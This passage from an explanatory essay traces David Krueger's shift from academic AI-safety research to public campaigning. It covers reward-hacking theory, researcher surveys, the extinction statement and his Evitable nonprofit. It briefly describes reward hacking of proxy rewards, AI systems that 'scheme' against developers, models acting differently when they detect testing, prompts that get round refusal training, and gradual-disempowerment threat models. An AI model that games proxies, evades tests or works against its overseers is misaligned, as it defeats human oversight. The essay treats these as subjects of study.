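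The paper's own example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose the owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. But suppose the robot may also toss a coin to decide, as in the last row of this table, which extends the example:

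| What the robot does | True value | Proxy: attic only | Proxy: attic and bedroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleans the attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cleans the bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Cleans the kitchen, and the attic if a coin lands heads | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The better proxy now fails too. It ranks the first row above the third, while the owner prefers the third.

The paper's first theorem generalises this. It applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, which roughly means that a policy can be adjusted slightly in every direction and stay inside the set. The set of all policies, including randomised ones, is an example. If two reward functions are unhackable on such a set, then either one of them gives every policy the same score or the two rank all the policies identically. So no proxy can be both simpler than the true reward and perfectly safe.

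The proof relies on expected reward being a weighted sum, in which the reward for each action in each situation is multiplied by how often the policy takes that action there. Each reward function therefore has a single direction of increase in the space of these frequencies. Unless two functions share the same direction, some small change of policy raises one and lowers the other. Considering only policies that score well on the proxy doesn't help, because that set also has room to move in every direction. For a finite list of policies, however, useful unhackable pairs always exist.

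Skalse and colleagues admitted that their definition was arguably too strict. It counts a proxy as hackable even if training would never find the troublesome policy, so a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking. They wrote in 2022 that people had usually avoided reward hacking in practice. Still, they concluded that rewards learned from human judgements are almost certainly hackable, and that developers should validate the resulting system before deploying it. Krueger wanted technical work to produce this kind of result, a proof that a common method has no general guarantee.

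Other researchers could then use the definition or criticize it, which they probably would not have done with a vague forum post. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) called it clearly too restrictive and proposed a replacement. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) called it canonical, noted that it was strict, and used it in a proof.

### Publishing in late 2026

The case for conferences assumes that reviewers catch mistakes and that outsiders can learn something about a paper from its acceptance. Both assumptions look weaker than they did in 2023. *Position* (2025), which calls for a conference track for refutations and critiques, argues that ML conferences accept and even highlight misleading or incorrect papers, and that other researchers then waste time building on them. Raffel, in *Throwback Thursday*, describes a "messy middle" of submissions for which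 acceptance is virtually a coin flip. According to Transformer, overworked reviewers increasingly have ChatGPT do their reviewing, and ICML has had to condemn the practice.

Review is also slow for such a fast-moving field. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months. If a decent paper has a 50% chance of acceptance each time, it needs two attempts on average, which take at least six months. That is a long time for anyone who, like Krueger, expects superhuman AI by about 2030.

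AI has made it much easier to write a paper, so not knowing how is a weaker excuse than it used to be. Getting a paper noticed is probably harder than writing one. In *Three Machine Learning Publication Venues for the Research Agent Era*, Raffel describes large numbers of AI-generated submissions to established venues and suggests a separate venue where AI reviews every paper within minutes for a small fee.

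Avoiding academic venues also has drawbacks. Transformer reports complaints from natural-language processing researchers that newcomers to interpretability ignore mainstream venues and so reinvent existing methods. Krueger's defenders had warned about this duplication. The article also cites a 2025 paper on research into whether AI systems "scheme", or secretly work against their developers. The paper warned that a small, close-knit group of authors could over-interpret what they saw, as researchers who taught language to apes had done 50 years earlier. Reviewers from outside the group are more likely to question an interpretation that everyone inside it shares.

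A suggestion from the 2023 thread still suits these conditions. A researcher can post a preprint, submit the paper for review to get criticism from strangers, and then decide whether finishing the process is worth the trouble. Others can read the work in the meantime, so a slow or careless review does less harm.

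## Did machine-learning researchers come round, and why did Krueger turn to public campaigning?

Krueger told the Canadian parliamentary committee that he had gone into machine learning hoping the experts would have good reasons not to worry about extinction, but found that hardly any of them had thought about it. For most of his time in the field the subject was taboo, and researchers feared that raising it would hurt their careers. He believes this set back public discussion of the risk by years. Naomi Saphra, who studies interpretability at Harvard, gave Transformer a similar account. She compared the usual attitude to people's suspicion of someone trying to recruit them to a religion.

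A taboo can persist after people's opinions have changed, because a researcher who is privately worried hears no colleague mention the subject, assumes nobody else is worried, and keeps quiet too. Krueger therefore had to change both what ML researchers believed and what they were willing to say in public.

### A reading list and a research agenda

In September 2022 Krueger posted an email he had written to an experienced ML researcher after several conversations in person. It contained a long reading list, including a research agenda he had helped to write, several newsletters and some peer-reviewed papers. He told the researcher that none of the proposed technical directions excited him much, and repeated his complaint that writing on the forums lacked rigour. He also warned other readers that he had compiled the list quickly, for one person.

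To explain why anyone should worry about extinction, the email linked to an article by Ajeya Cotra on why alignment could be hard and a report by Joe Carlsmith on AI systems that seek power, both well known among people who already worry. *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?* found that, of a set of readings, ML researchers liked Cotra's and Carlsmith's least and preferred a series by Jacob Steinhardt, who is an ML researcher himself. This suggests that people inside the safety community were poor judges of what would persuade people outside it, though the email may still have worked, since Krueger knew the recipient and could answer questions.

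The research agenda he helped to produce in 2024 was much better suited to that audience. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) sets out 18 unsolved problems and more than 200 research questions. Usman Anwar of Cambridge is the first of its 42 authors. Krueger, who is listed last, and Bengio were both advisers. The main text is about 100 pages long, and the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published the paper in September 2024.

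Seven of the problems concern scientific understanding of large language models, including how to measure what a model can do and how safety trades off against performance. Six concern the methods developers use to build and release models. The other five are "sociotechnical" and include whose values a model should follow and how governments might regulate it. Anwar and colleagues called the paper "a call to action for machine learning researchers", and wrote it so that a first-year graduate student could follow the technical parts. Each question is meant to be about the right size for a dissertation.

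One of the questions shows how this works as outreach. A language model can pick up a new task from examples in its prompt, without any change to the model. The question is whether some prompt could get a given model to do anything at all. If so, developers may never be able to train a model to refuse dangerous requests reliably, because some prompt will always get round the training. Earlier research had proved that even a fairly small model can, with the right prompt, approximate any continuous function. But the proof relied on unrealistically long prompts and on a model whose internal settings the researchers had chosen by hand. Nobody knew whether ordinary training would produce such a model.

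A student could spend a PhD on this question out of curiosity alone. Anwar and colleagues expected many of the problems in their agenda to interest readers who weren't motivated by safety, and they gave priority to problems that were "not speculative". This makes the agenda easier for an ML researcher to take up, but it also means the researcher can answer several of its questions without becoming more worried about extinction, whereas Krueger's theory of change depended on people being worried enough to support restrictions.

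### The one-sentence statement

Krueger's best-known attempt to break the taboo was the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published on 30 May 2023, a year before the agenda. The single-sentence statement said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of deep learning, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

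Krueger told the Canadian committee that he "initiated" the statement, and he used the same word in a 2025 appeal for donations. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published it and hosted the signatures. The Center's page names no initiator and lists Krueger among the other AI scientists, as an assistant professor at Cambridge. His claim therefore rests on his own account, which he has repeated in public. Probably he started the statement and the Center turned it into a public event.

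The Center explained that people could find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks. It wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared that concern, so that each expert would know that the others knew. This directly addressed the kind of taboo Krueger described. After May 2023, a young researcher who mentioned extinction could point to Hinton and Bengio.

A single sentence can attract so many signatures because it leaves out what signers might disagree about: how extinction would happen, when, and what to do about it. For the same reason, it commits them to very little. The company heads signed it and went on building more powerful systems. Some critics suspected them of inviting regulation that would hurt smaller competitors. That motive can't explain why the academics signed, and they made up most of the list. But another critic pointed out that professors could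 also sign and then carry on as before.

### What do the surveys show?

The best evidence on whether opinions changed comes from a series of surveys by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published in six leading AI venues during the previous year. About 15% of those contacted took part. The group had asked many of the same questions in summer 2022, which allows a comparison of opinions before and after both OpenAI's release of ChatGPT and the Statement.

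| Question | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Year by which machines have a 50% chance of outdoing people at every task | 2060 | 2047 |
| Chance that AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment (median) | 5% | 5% |
| The same question (mean) | 15.7% | 16.2% |
| Chance that human inability to control AI causes it (mean) | 20.5% | 19.4% |
| Share giving at least 10% to an extremely bad long-run outcome | 48% | 38% |

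Researchers came to expect powerful AI 13 years sooner, but their estimates of the danger hardly changed, and on the broadest question the estimates fell. The comparison isn't very precise, because only 149 people answered the first extinction question in 2022, and the mean could have risen by about four percentage points without the survey detecting it. But the survey would have detected a mass conversion to Krueger's view that extinction is more likely than not on the present course.

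The absolute numbers are less trustworthy than the changes. People asked about extinction through loss of control gave higher probabilities than people asked about extinction from AI in general, even though the first is only one way the second could happen. Grace and colleagues acknowledged that wording has large effects, and cited another study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam who regretted taking part in the survey, complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that it encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying a mechanism. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that it keeps its questions almost identical from one survey to the next so that it can report changes over time, which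 is a good defence of the comparison in the table but not of the 5% figure.

More researchers supported safety work than predicted disaster. In 2023, 70% thought society should prioritize AI safety research more, and 54% called the alignment problem very important or among the most important problems in the field. But they did not generally think that working on alignment now was more valuable than working on other problems in AI.

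A newer survey suggests that few researchers see extinction as their main worry about AI. In June and July 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, invited nearly 100,000 authors of AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses. Asked for their single biggest worry about AI, only 3% of respondents named existential risk, and another 4% named alignment and control. More named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and the effect on jobs (7%). Overall, 87% thought that the benefits of AI matched or outweighed its risks.

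O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3% as a corrective to the focus of "AI safety" on long-term, speculative risks. They also criticise the AI Impacts survey for treating researchers as forecasters. The results of the two surveys are compatible, however, because someone can think that AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. The samples also differ, as O'Donovan and colleagues included scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it, whereas Grace and colleagues sampled only researchers from the conferences and journals where Krueger wanted safety researchers to publish.

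Many researchers also don't know the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with a background in AI, mostly academics. It found that 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, though 43% also thought that people generally overstate them. Among the academics, 70% had at most heard the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as protecting themselves. The respondents least familiar with the arguments were also the least concerned. Field concluded that communication should start with basic concepts. That may be right, but the causation could run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. The sample was small, only one person in ten responded,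 and most of the safety researchers in it came from a single Cambridge fellowship.

### Who changed their minds, and what changed them?

Krueger told the Canadian committee that more researchers have become concerned over the years. Safety has certainly become a respectable research topic. Saphra told Transformer that it was now a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments, which had no shortage of students wanting to work on it.

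This is hard to credit to academic outreach. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, two months before the Statement came out. Researchers who began to take the risk seriously in 2023 had probably just used a machine that could hold a conversation and write code. Separating the effect of outreach from the effect of these releases would require comparing researchers the outreach reached with similar researchers it didn't, before and after, which none of these surveys does.

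A signatory who later reviewed the announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, credited ChatGPT with making it acceptable to say that AI could become very capable, and the Statement with making it acceptable to say that AI could cause extinction. This fits the survey results quite well, because people can become more willing to voice a view without changing the probabilities they give on a questionnaire. But the two effects may not be separable, because without ChatGPT the Statement might have attracted far fewer famous names and much less press.

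In the surveys, the share of researchers who wanted more priority for safety research rose between 2016 and 2022 and then barely changed. Most of the increase therefore came before ChatGPT, and before Krueger's Cambridge group, which was about a year old in summer 2022, could have had much influence. Earlier advocates and the steady progress of AI during those years may partly explain the increase.

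### From government to Evitable

Krueger had hoped that governments would respond more strongly once so many experts had spoken out. He joined the founding team of Britain's AI Safety Institute as a research director, helped set it up for about six months, and left in early 2024. He told Mattila that he left mainly because he couldn't continue his public outreach while he worked there, and because he thought the institute's mixture of technical research and safety testing was inadequate to the risk and gave "false assurances".

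He stated the objection to testing more precisely in Canada, where he said existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. A tester can try only some of the situations a system will meet, and a capable model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. This is a strong argument against treating a passed test as enough reason to release a system, but a weaker one against testing itself, since a failed test is the sort of evidence Krueger had wanted his own lab to produce.

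He moved to Montreal the same year and kept up some technical research. Forum posts by Krueger and his co-authors include one from November 2024 on steering language models by altering their internal activity, and one from July 2025 on using that activity to detect high-stakes conversations. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper he wrote with several colleagues and posted in January 2025, argues that companies, governments and other institutions serve human interests partly because they need people to run them. As AI takes over that work step by step, these institutions may stop serving those interests, and humanity could permanently lose control without any AI system seizing it.

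If that is right, even a complete technical solution to alignment would leave some of the risk. Krueger described the mechanism to Mattila as "adopt or die". A company that lets AI make its decisions outcompetes one that waits for a human manager, so the owners who grow richest are those who no longer decide how their money is used. ML researchers can't fix this with a better training method, but voters and governments could, which helps explain why Krueger addressed them next.

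Krueger announced his nonprofit, Evitable (the opposite of "inevitable"), in November 2025. In *AI is not inevitable*, he argued that the barriers to stopping the development of superintelligence are "political, not technical". He proposed getting rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. The supply chain runs through a few companies, so governments could monitor it. No country would have to give up superintelligence, because it doesn't exist yet. He said he didn't know whether this was the best plan, but he hadn't heard a better one.

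Evitable set out to inform and organise the public. It planned to spend early 2026 getting media coverage and testing messages, then build coalitions, and finally turn the American midterm elections into a "referendum" on whether frontier AI development should continue. At the time of its appeal, Krueger was paying for it himself and private donors had tentatively promised $40,000, far less than the $1.33 million that had launched his research group. The appeal acknowledged that the campaign could polarise the issue along party lines, as happened with climate change in the United States, or damage the reputation of AI safety researchers in general. Reputational damage could also set back the older strategy, because a campaign that struck academics as alarmist could undo some of the respectability that safety research had gained with them.

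### A sceptic's challenge

Mattila, who interviewed Krueger in 2026, doubted both the predicted catastrophe and the proposed remedy. He accepted that a doomsday scenario was possible but said that nobody had shown him how it would happen, and that the burden of proof lay with those who wanted to restrict basic freedoms. He asked how AI could take charge of a village that had barely received basic technology, and argued that people are very good at resisting new technology, even when it would benefit them.

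Krueger admitted that "we do not actually know" what the path would look like. He argued that human labour currently limits how fast anyone can build machines, and that this limit disappears once robots can mine, manufacture and design more robots. Places that refuse AI would not be safe, he said, because they would grow weaker than those that adopt it. Mattila observed that many poor countries are already at an overwhelming disadvantage and remain sovereign. Krueger replied that many of them are puppet states in practice, and that richer countries leave others alone partly because they have plenty of other things to do. This makes a loss of power easier to imagine than extinction, which would also require the automated economy to keep expanding until it took the resources people need to survive.

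Mattila then asked whether governments could simply require a human to approve important decisions. Krueger thought this would take "unprecedented levels of surveillance", because AI is software that people can run on their own computers. He thought removing the specialised chips would be less intrusive, since inspectors would watch factories and data centres rather than consumer devices. This partly answers Mattila's worry about state power, but it doesn't explain how rival governments would convince each other that nobody was building superintelligence in secret. Krueger said their leaders should be discussing that problem "around the clock".

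These exchanges reflect a disagreement about how to act under uncertainty. Krueger wrote when he launched Evitable that the risk is not worth taking if there is any "non-horrible" way to avoid it. By that rule, he doesn't need to convince anyone that extinction is more likely than not, and the 5% that the median ML researcher gave in 2023 might be enough. Mattila's stronger arguments against stopping are therefore the prosperity that AI might bring and the danger of giving governments so much control over computing.

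### Did Krueger give up on the academic strategy?

There is a good case that Krueger has turned away from university research. He is on leave from his university post for 2026 and isn't accepting new students, so the number of people he has mentored, his only numerical argument for academia, has stopped growing. He has also become more pessimistic about research. While at Cambridge, he wrote to the Future of Life Institute that technical work might play an important role. He later told the Canadian committee that thousands of papers had not solved the problem of controlling superintelligent AI, and that no amount of investment should be expected to solve it in the foreseeable future. The topics listed for the 2026 episode of For Humanity in which he discussed Evitable include "why research alone won't save us".

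On the other reading, he is carrying out the plan he always had. In a 2021 post on choosing a career, he already expected that radical governance and activism would probably be necessary. While he was at Cambridge, his profile at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk described his work as technical research together with "education, outreach, governance, and advocacy". Evitable also uses his academic career to attract support. Its appeal lists the founder's credentials as one of three things that set it apart from similar organisations, and one donor gave Krueger's training under Bengio as a reason to contribute.

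The second reading explains the campaigning well but not the pause in supervision, since he could have campaigned while running a lab as a professor, as he did in 2023. His timelines explain the pause better, since a student who started now would graduate at about the time he expects superhuman AI. He also had less reason to make persuading his colleagues his priority. By the middle of 2023, some of the most eminent people in the field had publicly endorsed his concern, and governments still hadn't imposed the restrictions he wanted. Winning over more ML researchers might have helped, but their lack of support was no longer the obvious obstacle.
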